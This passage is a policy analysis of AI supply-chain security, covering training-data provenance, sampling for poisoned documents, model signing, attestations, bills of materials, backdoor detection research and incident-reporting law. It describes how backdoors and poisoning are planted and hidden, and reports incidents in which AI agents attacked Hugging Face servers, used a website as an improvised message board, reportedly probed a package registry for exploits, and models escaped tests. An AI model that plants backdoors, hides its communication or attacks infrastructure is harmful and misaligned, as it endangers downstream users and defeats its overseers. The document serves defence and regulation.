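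A law should define "source" once and use it consistently. A record-keeping rule in GB/T 45652 requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, which allows no more than 100 sources of each type. GB/T 45654 counts a single domain name as a source, and no ordinary web dataset could comply with the 1% rule under that definition. The drafters presumably had broader categories in mind.

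| | EU template | AB 2013 | GB/T 45654 | GB/T 45652 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Copyright and other rights | Public transparency | Content control and service safety | Data security and content control |
| Smallest unit with a recorded source | Dataset or domain name | Dataset | Item, for self-collected data | Document |
| Time of collection | Month | General period | Timestamp, for self-collected data | Only for AI-generated data |
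| Hash | No | No | No | No |
| Main reader | The public | The public | Assessors | Assessors |

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has voluntary provenance standards that define metadata to accompany a dataset from one business to the next, including who issued the dataset, how and when the data was generated, and what licence applies. Because the information reaches the buyer, it is more useful downstream than a summary on the developer's website. However, the metadata describes the dataset as a whole, so someone who bought a dataset of web pages would learn who compiled it but not when a crawler copied a particular page.

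For web data, a security rule needs one entry per document. Storing these entries is manageable even for large crawls. At 200 bytes each, a billion entries take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Recording an author for each passage would help with comments planted under somebody else's article, but a crawler usually can't tell who wrote what. A workable clause might read: "For each document in its training data, the developer shall hold, or be able to obtain within five working days, the source, capture time and hash." The words "be able to obtain" let a small developer rely on records that a web archive or host already keeps.

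### What sampling can find

Regulators often inspect large collections by taking a random sample, but this is a poor way to find poisoned documents because there may be so few of them.

Suppose a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a reviewer examines n documents chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a chance of n/10⁹ of being in the sample. The chance that all 250 stay out of it is about (1 − n/10⁹)²⁵⁰, so the chance of getting at least one is:

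1 − (1 − n/10⁹)²⁵⁰

| Documents sampled | Chance that at least one is poisoned |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 2.8 million | 50% |
| 12 million | 95% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% |

At one minute per document, reading 12 million documents would take one person about 100 years of full-time work. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which may look ordinary.

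The first and last rows of the table match China's numbers for a dataset of this size. Under GB/T 45654, assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 10% of the data with software such as keyword filters. The hand check would almost certainly miss all 250 documents. The software check would include about 25 of them, but it screens for illegal and unhealthy content. That category includes "false and harmful information", which might cover a wrong dose, but a keyword filter can't check whether a dose is correct.

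The pass marks are also too loose to prevent poisoning. A dataset passes if at least 96% of the hand-checked items and 98% of the software-checked items are acceptable. In a software check of 100 million documents, up to two million could fail and the dataset would still pass. GB/T 45654 also lets a company collect from a source as long as no more than 5% of the sampled content is bad. These limits make sense for reducing how much offensive material a model learns from, but an attacker can plant a backdoor with far less bad data than they allow.

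GB/T 45652 does address poisoning separately. It recommends that companies check for poisoned data and repair or remove it, and it distinguishes data meant to make a model worse in general from data meant to cause errors on particular inputs. But assessors treat the check as optional. The standard is stricter about fine-tuning data for specialised fields, where companies must look for false, misleading or altered content. This might have caught the wrong dose if the page had been in a medical fine-tuning set, but in the example the page went into the base model's general training data.

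Provenance records can make sampling more effective by showing where to look. A reviewer could concentrate on websites that recently changed hands, or on pages that differ from last year's copy. Suppose this narrowed the search to 10 million documents that included 200 of the 250 poisoned ones. A random sample of 100,000 would then have about an 87% chance of containing at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognise it, but comparing the page with last year's copy would show that the dose had changed.

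Random sampling is also a good way to check the records themselves. If a developer has no source or capture time for 1% of its documents, an inspector who asks for the records of 1,000 random documents is almost certain to find a gap. GB/T 45652 uses this method, with at least 1,000 samples for each type of source, and a drafter could adopt it without changes.

### Who may see the record

Developers treat their choice of training data as a trade secret, and xAI is challenging AB 2013 partly on that ground. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only general facts about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Popular AI reports that xAI also considers the law too vague and says it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

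In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. LawAI accepts that xAI probably has valuable secrets about how it handles data, but finds it much less clear that a high-level summary would expose them.

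A record of every page would show competitors exactly what a developer had collected and what its filters kept, and it would give attackers a list of websites worth targeting. AB 2013 contains no exemption for trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out. A law that required much more detail would need such an exemption or limits on who could see the record.

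The second option is better for security, because an exemption could let a developer withhold the record from investigators too. The developer could publish only the names and versions of its public datasets and the root of a hash tree covering the whole record. The root does not reveal which pages the record contains. A regulator that later demanded the record could recompute the root and confirm that the developer had not rewritten the record after an incident. The regulator would still need spot checks to find out whether the record was accurate, because a matching root does not show that.

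Website owners need to know only whether a developer used a compromised copy of their site. The pharmacists' association, for example, would ask about copies of its page from the nine days when the dose was wrong. The Commission already recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary. A security law could require developers to answer any owner who reports an intrusion and proves control of the site. Rivals could learn little because they could ask only about their own websites.

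Product makers need an intermediate level of detail. The company that makes the hospital chatbot needs to know which version of which dataset went into its base model, but it doesn't need a list of a billion addresses. Knowing the dataset and version would let it act on a public warning without waiting for the developer to contact it.

### How long to keep it

It would be safer for the developer to keep the record for as long as it offers the model, and for some years afterwards, than for a fixed period such as three years. A fixed period is easy to understand and enforce, but a company may keep an old model in a product for longer than that, and a backdoor may go unnoticed for just as long. As a precedent, Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. For an open-weight model, the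 period could run from the last release, because the developer can't know when people stop using it.

The drafter also has to decide whether somebody must keep the documents themselves. A hash can show that two versions of a page differ, but nobody can recover the page's text from it. If the association corrects its page and every archive deletes the old copy, investigators may never learn which number the attacker changed. Web archives and dataset hosts are better placed to keep the copies than thousands of developers, although a developer should keep any data that nobody else holds.

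Long retention conflicts with privacy when documents contain personal data. EU law lets people demand the erasure of their data in some circumstances, and GB/T 45652 requires companies to delete people's information on request within a set time. A hash tree makes deletion easier to reconcile with provenance. The developer can delete a document but keep its hash, and all the other documents can still be checked against the root.

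Even so, the remaining hash may not be anonymous. If the document contained only a name and a telephone number, someone could hash likely combinations until one matched. Adding a long random value to each document before hashing prevents this, as long as the developer deletes that value along with the document. The web address may also name a person, so the law should let the developer replace the address with a note saying when and why it removed the entry.

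### Tracing harm back to its source

When a website owner reports an intrusion, the developer can search its records by address and date, then list the models that trained on the affected copies. Tracing a bad answer back to its source is harder. If a doctor reports the wrong dose, the developer can search its training data for the medicine's name and compare the doses it finds. This should work for a rarely prescribed medicine, which few pages mention. It would not work for a backdoor if the investigators did not know the trigger, or for number lists that carry a hidden preference. Statistical methods can estimate which documents most influenced an answer, but they are approximate and require a lot of computation for large models. They are better for choosing which documents to examine than for proving where the fault came from. For better evidence, the developer could train two small models,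 one with the suspicious documents and one without, and see whether only the first reproduces the fault.

Products that use someone else's model also need a record identifying that model. The Commission's template requires a developer that modifies a general-purpose model to name the original and link to its summary where one exists. A security rule could require everyone who builds on a model to do the same and to specify the exact version. An investigator could then trace the hospital chatbot to the base model and then to the dataset.

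Records of when each batch entered training would help with the repair. If the altered page entered in the final week of training, the developer may be able to go back to a copy of the model saved before then instead of starting again.

A regulator could test a developer's provenance records without waiting for an attack. Once a year, it could choose 100 documents at random from the developer's training data and ask where each one came from and when it was copied. It could also name a website and a range of dates, and ask which of the developer's models were trained on pages from that site in that period. A developer that took three months to answer would fail, even if all the records existed.

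## Writing a model-integrity standard

A standard can require a developer to sign a model's files, record how it made them, and test the model before release. These measures let a downstream company check whether anyone has swapped or edited a file. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model contains no backdoor, so a standard has to treat the files and the model's behaviour differently.

### Signing the whole release

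The simplest requirement is to publish weights in a file format that cannot run code, which rules out malicious pickle files. The next is to sign the release. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a specification for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A program computes and lists the hash of every file in the release, and the developer signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, recompute the hashes and see whether any file has changed. The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

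Hugging Face offered signing with GPG, an older system, but developers rarely used it. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, suggest this was because managing long-lived keys took too much work and was too easy to get wrong. OpenSSF now recommends Sigstore, a service that removes the need for long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where a company can look for models that an insider has signed in its name. A short-lived certificate is also much less useful to a thief than a long-lived one like those OpenAI had to replace after the TanStack attack.

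Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In OpenSSF's July 2026 interview *Signing the Future*, Mihai Maruseac describes work with the model hub Kaggle to sign models automatically on upload. Version 1.1 of the signing software came out in October 2025, and version 1.2 was due soon at the time of the interview.

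A standard has to specify which files the signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign the weights but not the templates, which add text around a user's request before the model receives it. An attacker can edit a template and change the product's answers while the signature on the weights stays valid. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents this, so the standard should require both for every file that a computer loads to run the model.

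Somebody also has to check the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers have started signing models, but companies that run them still have to arrange the checks themselves. Maruseac recommends checking when a developer uploads a model to a hub, when a company deploys it, and when someone uses it to build another model. The software that loads models could check signatures automatically and stop if a check fails.

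The standard must also specify whose signature to expect. Mithril Security could have signed its edited copy of GPT-J itself, and a user who checked only that the signature was valid would have accepted the copy. A clause might read: "Before loading a model, the deployer shall confirm that the named developer signed every file, and shall not load the model if the check fails."

### Recording how a developer made the model

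A signature covers the finished files but not the process that produced them. For ordinary software, the best-known scheme for recording that process is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Version 1.2, released in November 2025, has separate levels for managing source code and for building software from it (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Build* sets out the building levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
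|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Honest mistakes; an attacker can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened service that isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from them | Most tampering during the build |

A training run could have a similar attestation. It would list the hashes of the starting model, the dataset and the finished weights, the version of the training code, and the names of the people who approved the run. The developer's training system should produce it automatically, because an employee who fills in a form afterwards can leave things out.

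But SLSA does not cover producers who intentionally make malicious software, and it rates a package separately from the components inside it. The second limit is serious for AI because a developer could train a model on a poisoned dataset using a level 3 service, and the training run would still qualify for level 3.

Training also lacks the best check available for ordinary software, which is to rebuild it from source code and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the volunteers behind Debian, a free operating system, have made over 96% of its packages reproducible in their tests. Anyone can rebuild one of these packages, and a mismatched hash points to tampering. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* explains why this check fails for training. Chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, and the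 tiny differences build up over millions of steps. Two runs on the same machines produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with them, so a mismatched hash is not evidence of an attack. An attacker who controls the training computers can therefore produce a model with a backdoor and a valid attestation.

The paper suggests that outsiders use hashes to check data preparation, file conversion and compression, which developers can often make exactly repeatable. Outsiders would then have to rely on an attestation only for the training itself. A standard could adopt this approach by requiring developers to publish what an outsider needs to repeat each repeatable step.

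Developers should also log access to the weights during training. Maruseac mentions a case in which interns sabotaged a colleague's work by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, before training restarted from it. A log that recorded only copying, the main concern of the EU Code of Practice, would have missed this. The log has to record every change, including those made by people with permission, who must not be able to edit the log. The training system can also hash each checkpoint when saving it and refuse to restart from a checkpoint whose hash no longer matches.

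### What goes in the bill of materials

A buyer can use an AI bill of materials to see what the signed files are and where they came from. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that CycloneDX added fields for models and datasets in 2023, and that SPDX followed with version 3.0.

CycloneDX and SPDX are both changing quickly. Ecma International made CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard in December 2025 (*Standard ECMA-424*, 2025). According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*, the next version is due in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. SPDX 3.0 is a draft at ISO (2026). SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 in January but warned that some features might still change. A statute should therefore list the facts a bill of materials must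 contain and let a regulator decide which format versions are acceptable.

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to record a model's version, files, datasets and "pedigree", meaning the models it came from. One of its examples describes an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and names the original as its ancestor, but doesn't specify which version of the original files the adapted model was built from. If an intruder had replaced Meta's files for a week, nobody could tell from this record whether the adapted model was affected. A standard should therefore require a hash for every ancestor, not just "a CycloneDX document".

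A model may have several ancestors, because some developers merge models by averaging their weights and others train a small model to imitate a larger one. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* argues that existing attestation schemes assume a single parent, and that bills of materials describe individual items without connecting them. Bill-of-materials formats can partly handle this. CycloneDX accepts a list of ancestors, and the SPDX 3.1 candidate has 76 types of relationship, up from 59 (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). But suppliers have to fill in this information, and they can lie. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that neither format verifies a model's claimed ancestry cryptographically. Including the bill of materials in the signed release at least makes the supplier answerable for it and prevents anyone from changing it unnoticed.

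With enough of these records, tracing could become routine. OpenSSF's GUAC tool combines them, and Maruseac describes a future in which someone marks a dataset as bad and GUAC lists every model trained on it. In the pharmacists' example, the research group could mark its dataset, and the makers of all three products would learn that their products were affected.

### One model, signed, fine-tuned, compressed and re-uploaded

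Suppose a developer signs and publishes a base model. A medical software firm fine-tunes it on hospital letters. A volunteer compresses the result to run on a laptop and uploads it to a hub, and someone else uploads a copy under another account. A clinic downloads that copy.

The firm can fully verify the developer's signature before it fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the signature no longer matches. The firm can sign its own version and attest that it started from the developer's file, but nobody can confirm that claim by repeating the training.

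Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely to save memory. It changes the file again, so the firm's signature no longer matches. The volunteer can add a signature, but it would be just as valid on a file the volunteer had tampered with. To confirm that the compressed file came from the firm's, someone has to repeat the compression and get the same result.

Liu and Tsai tested whether the compression could be repeated for the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None of the 198 repositories that contained a model file recorded everything needed to do so. The original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a full record of the software environment, for which GGUF has no field.

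The difficulty of recreating compressed model files is much easier to fix than the problem with training. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories, and the published documentation was enough for only one. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding, and a list of how precisely to store each part of the model. With these, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor, and five on another. The setting that made results agree between processors had a negligible effect on the quality of the model they tested.

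The volunteer must also publish the calibration file, which contains statistics that guide the compression. When Liu and Tsai recalculated a calibration file from the same text, it differed slightly from the original, and so did 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed model.

The standard should require an exact match rather than a near match. Liu and Tsai found that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights and hide the changes among innocent rounding differences. Their statistical test missed a carefully targeted edit entirely.

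| Step | Does the developer's signature still match? | Who can sign the new file? | Can an outsider repeat the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model released | Yes | The developer | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | The firm | No |
| Compression | No | The volunteer | Yes, with the settings and calibration file |
| Re-upload | No | Nobody needs to; the volunteer's signature still matches | Yes, by comparing hashes |

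The last step leaves the file unchanged, so the volunteer's signature remains valid at the new address. But whoever re-uploads the model may leave out the signature and the bill of materials, and then the clinic sees only a familiar name.

Suppose everyone keeps perfect records, but the developer trained the base model on the pharmacists' altered page and the model learned the wrong dose. The developer's signature is genuine. The firm's attestation is accurate, and none of its hospital letters mentions the medicine. The volunteer compresses the model faithfully, and anyone who repeats the compression gets the same file. The clinic can check all of this and find no fault, because a signature shows who released a file, not how the model behaves. The records help only after someone notices the wrong dose and wants to trace it.

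Testing the original model may not be enough, because attackers can prepare weights that behave normally until somebody compresses them. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that repeating the compression does not detect this attack. Whoever distributes a compressed model should therefore test the compressed version.

### What tests for backdoors can find

TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, was the largest public effort to find backdoors in finished models. It started in 2020 and focused on models after training because buyers often cannot see the training data. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators from NIST and three other laboratories tested them on models the teams had not seen. NIST hosted a public leaderboard. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors.

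Reese and colleagues describe two main methods in the final report. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models to compare them with, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it needs far more computation. Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models until their makers substantially reworked them.

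The teams also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a backdoor. A positive test is therefore a reason to investigate or repair the model, but it doesn't prove that anyone attacked it.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider the traditional detection methods obsolete. These models have too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

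Testing also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir show how a malicious developer could add a hidden check to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The check changes the classifier's answer if small details of the input conceal a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can create such an input. A tester who can submit inputs and see the answers has no practical way to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

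A tester who could inspect the model might notice the added check. The paper also describes a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that a problem from lattice-based cryptography is hard to solve, and it applies to a simple learning method called random Fourier features, where the developer tampers only with the method's random numbers. It does not cover language models trained in the usual way.

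If their assumptions hold, these results rule out any general test that could certify every model as free of backdoors. Some backdoors may still be detectable. The attacker in the theorem controls how the developer builds or trains the model, while someone who plants web pages has much less control and may leave traces.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that looks for those traces. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training text, then searches them for phrases that cause unusual internal activity and unusually predictable answers. The researchers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It needs access to the model's weights. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same response, so it would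 be less reliable against a backdoor that writes different insecure code each time.

Testers' level of access also matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The result supports giving outside testers more than a customer's access, although four teams is a small sample and a concealed goal is not the same as a backdoor.

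False alarms limit how a hub can use a scanner. Suppose a hub has a million models, of which 100 contain backdoors, and its scanner catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would flag 90 dangerous models and about 10,000 harmless ones. The hub could not reasonably delete every flagged model, but a hospital testing one model could investigate an alarm.

A regulator can fairly require a developer to test the exact version it releases, give outside testers the weights and training data, and investigate every alarm. It can also require a trial to show that the test works. The developer would give the testers copies of the model, some with backdoors planted by a separate team, and report how many of the backdoors the testers found and how many clean copies they wrongly flagged. An inspector could check those figures. The figures would apply only to the kinds of backdoor in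 the trial, so the regulator should update the trial as attacks change. A regulator cannot fairly demand a certificate that no backdoor exists, or treat a missed backdoor as proof that the developer was careless.

### Proving which data a model learned from

An attestation of a training run normally depends on the developer's word about the data. One proposed check is "proof of learning" (Jia et al., 2021), in which the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A verifier then repeats the stretches of training in which the weights changed most and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the saved ones.

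Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe another check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just seen. If the developer says it trained the model on a batch of documents right before a checkpoint, but the model shows no such advantage on them, the training record may be false.

Repeating 1% of a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million, which a regulator might spend after a serious incident but not on every model. Storing checkpoints is cheaper. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model take up 26 terabytes, although the extra information needed to restart training can make that several times larger.

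Spot checks of this kind are much better at catching a developer that lies about most of its data than one that hides a small addition. If an insider slipped all the poisoned documents into one of a thousand stretches, a verifier who repeated ten at random would have a 1% chance of picking it. Choosing the stretches with the largest changes would help only if the poisoned documents had caused one of those changes. And if the documents were already in the developer's declared dataset, even a perfect proof would only confirm that the model had learned from them.

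Cryptographers can also prove that a training run followed a stated procedure without revealing the data, which would suit developers with trade secrets. But in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times more parameters and need many thousands of steps. Special hardware that records what a computer ran may be more practical, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* says it is not yet available at the scale of the largest training runs.

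For now, a standard could require the developer to publish the root of its dataset's hash tree before training starts and to save checkpoints at regular intervals. A regulator could then repeat part of the run.

### Duties on model hubs

A hub doesn't train the models it hosts, so it can't reasonably answer for how they all behave, but it does control names, accounts and downloads.

The hub should confirm the identity of any account that claims to represent an organisation, for example by checking that the account holder controls the organisation's website. Maruseac notes that several Hugging Face accounts have offered Llama models, and that security researchers set up some of these accounts to show that a familiar name does not guarantee authenticity. Hobbyists could remain anonymous as long as the hub labelled their accounts unverified. The hub should also permanently reserve the names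 of deleted accounts, which would have stopped Unit 42's substitutions.

When a developer uploads a signed model, the hub can check the signature and display a badge. Users who don't trust the hub can check the signature themselves. The badge should read something like "publisher confirmed", because a user could easily take "verified" to mean that someone had tested the model for backdoors.

A standard can reasonably require hubs to scan uploads for malicious code. Scanners miss some of it, but hubs can run them automatically and they stop real attacks. Scanning every model's weights for backdoors produces too many false alarms to be a reasonable requirement yet.

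Hubs could help most with compressed copies. They could use the upload form to ask for the exact parent model, the software version, the settings and the calibration file, then repeat the compression for popular models and report whether the hashes match. Few publishers would need to cooperate, since the 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai examined came from only 61 publishers. Of the 19 repositories whose documentation stated the version of the compression software, 18 came from two publishers who use standard templates, so changing a few templates could improve the records for many models.

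### Requiring a process or a result

A standard can require that the files users receive match the list the developer signed. An inspector can test this in minutes, whatever signing software the developer used.

The equivalent requirement for behaviour would be "the model shall contain no backdoors". No inspector can confirm that, so the standard has to require a process, such as testing and keeping records. A developer could meet that requirement by running a weak scanner and filing the report. Trials with planted backdoors reduce this risk because they measure how well the process finds backdoors.

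The drafter also has to decide which developers the standard covers. The EU and California base their heaviest duties on the computation used in training, which a developer can calculate before it releases a model and an outsider can estimate. That measure makes sense for risks that grow with a model's abilities, but it is a poor guide to the risk of upstream attacks, because attackers can poison small models too, and one small model can be part of thousands of products.

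A model's reach, the number of people and products that depend on it, is a better measure of the harm an attacker could cause. But nobody knows a model's reach before release, and the figures are unreliable afterwards. Automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, an attacker could inflate a rival's download count, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see the copies that companies share internally.

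The inexpensive duties should apply to every model published for others to build on, whatever its size. Anyone releasing such a model could use a safe format, sign the release and include a short bill of materials. Outside testing and saved checkpoints cost much more, so they should be required only above a threshold of either computation or reach. For models above the computation threshold, these duties would apply from the start of training. A developer whose model crossed the reach threshold after release would get a few months to arrange the tests, but it could not go back and save checkpoints, so that duty would start with its next model.

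A testing duty based on reach can also fall on someone who cannot afford it. A student's small model might become popular without earning any money, and the student might delete it rather than pay for the required tests. The companies that sell products built on such a model should have to pay for the tests instead.

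## Reporting an attack and warning everyone downstream

A developer that discovers a backdoor in a model it has already released may have no legal duty to tell anybody. Most reporting rules apply only after an injury, an outage or a break-in, and most of the reports go to regulators. The companies that built products on the model may learn about the backdoor late or not at all.

### Who must report, and how soon

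Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports that vary by type of harm. Article 73 of the Act sets similar deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, in force since 11 September 2026, has the shortest deadline of these EU rules.

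| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
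| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national regulators | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 hours |
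| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, to the state | The same kinds of incident | 72 hours |

The reporting deadlines start at different times. Under the Code, the developer's deadline runs from when it learns that its model was involved. In the pharmacists' example, a doctor who sees a wrong dose takes it for an ordinary chatbot mistake, so the base model's developer may never learn enough for its deadline to start. Article 73 is stricter about some incidents, because the 15 days can also run from when the deployer, such as a hospital, becomes aware of the incident.

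Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it probably covers no systems yet, because the amending law also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 73 leaves most incidents with medical devices to the EU's medical-device law. If the hospital chatbot is a medical device and its advice injures a child, its maker reports the injury under that law, usually within 10 days if the child's condition has seriously and unexpectedly worsened.

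### A backdoor found before anyone is hurt

Suppose a developer finds that an odd phrase makes its released model write insecure code, and sees no sign that anyone has used it. This is the best time to warn people, but few of the conditions that trigger a report are met.

Article 73 does not apply, even if the model is part of a high-risk system, because the malfunction has not led to any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025).

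SB 53 explicitly covers unauthorised modification of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls. A backdoored model might do that, but the incident must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a tendency to write insecure code may not.

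The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring manufacturers to report an upstream attack. A backdoor that nobody has triggered is not yet a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, but a security incident counts as severe if it is "capable of" damaging a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or of introducing malicious code. An incident can therefore qualify before it does any damage. This wording works well for a compromised software package but less well for a model that learned its backdoor from planted web pages, because nobody broke into the manufacturer's systems and the model may not count as software.

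The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, which describes the untriggered backdoor well. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework. If a serious incident happens later, their report on it must include any near misses that seem connected. None of these measures requires a separate report on the near miss.

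The AI Office might still find out through the Model Report that each signatory gives it, which explains why the signatory considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. If a near miss materially undermines that explanation, the signatory must update the report. It has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and then five business days to send it to the Office. A backdoor in an agent used by thousands of companies could meet this test, but a wrong dose for one rare medicine would not.

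Even a break-in at the developer is not clearly reportable. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, but the Act's definition of a serious incident has no category for them, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail. A developer could therefore argue that an intruder who altered its weights without hurting anyone had not caused a serious incident. The better reading is that such breaches are reportable, because the drafters would not have set a deadline for something nobody had to report. To avoid the argument, a new rule should name the alteration of weights or training data as a trigger for reporting.

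One poisoned dataset can also cause many small errors at different companies, none serious enough to report, so a regulator that saw only the serious cases could easily miss the pattern. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming single failures with a single cause. The article is about AI systems that interact, but the objection applies equally to products that share a component.

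### The Hugging Face break-in and the next one

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Code's reference to cyberattacks supports the claim that the break-in was reportable, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and took over some of its servers. OpenAI notified the AI Office. It traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so if the five-day reporting period began then, its initial report was due by 25 July.

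The wording of the Act could also allow a similar incident to go unreported. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer whose unreleased model broke out of a test could argue that it had no duty to report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same uncertainty about models that escape a testing environment. One of the two models behind the July attack was unreleased. If both had been, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting it.

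By contrast, the Code's signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definitions. This leaves a serious gap for upstream attacks, because poisoned data enters a model before release, and an insider can alter a checkpoint during the same period.

Developers also decide for themselves whether an incident is serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report on two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, independent researchers said its agents targeted RubyGems, a registry of shared software packages, in May and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents used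 the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

If the researchers are right, the RubyGems incident came close to being an upstream attack, since someone who controls a package registry can reach every company that downloads from it. Outsiders made the incident public about four months later. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where the EU was affected, so it cannot be relying on the reports it receives for this information.

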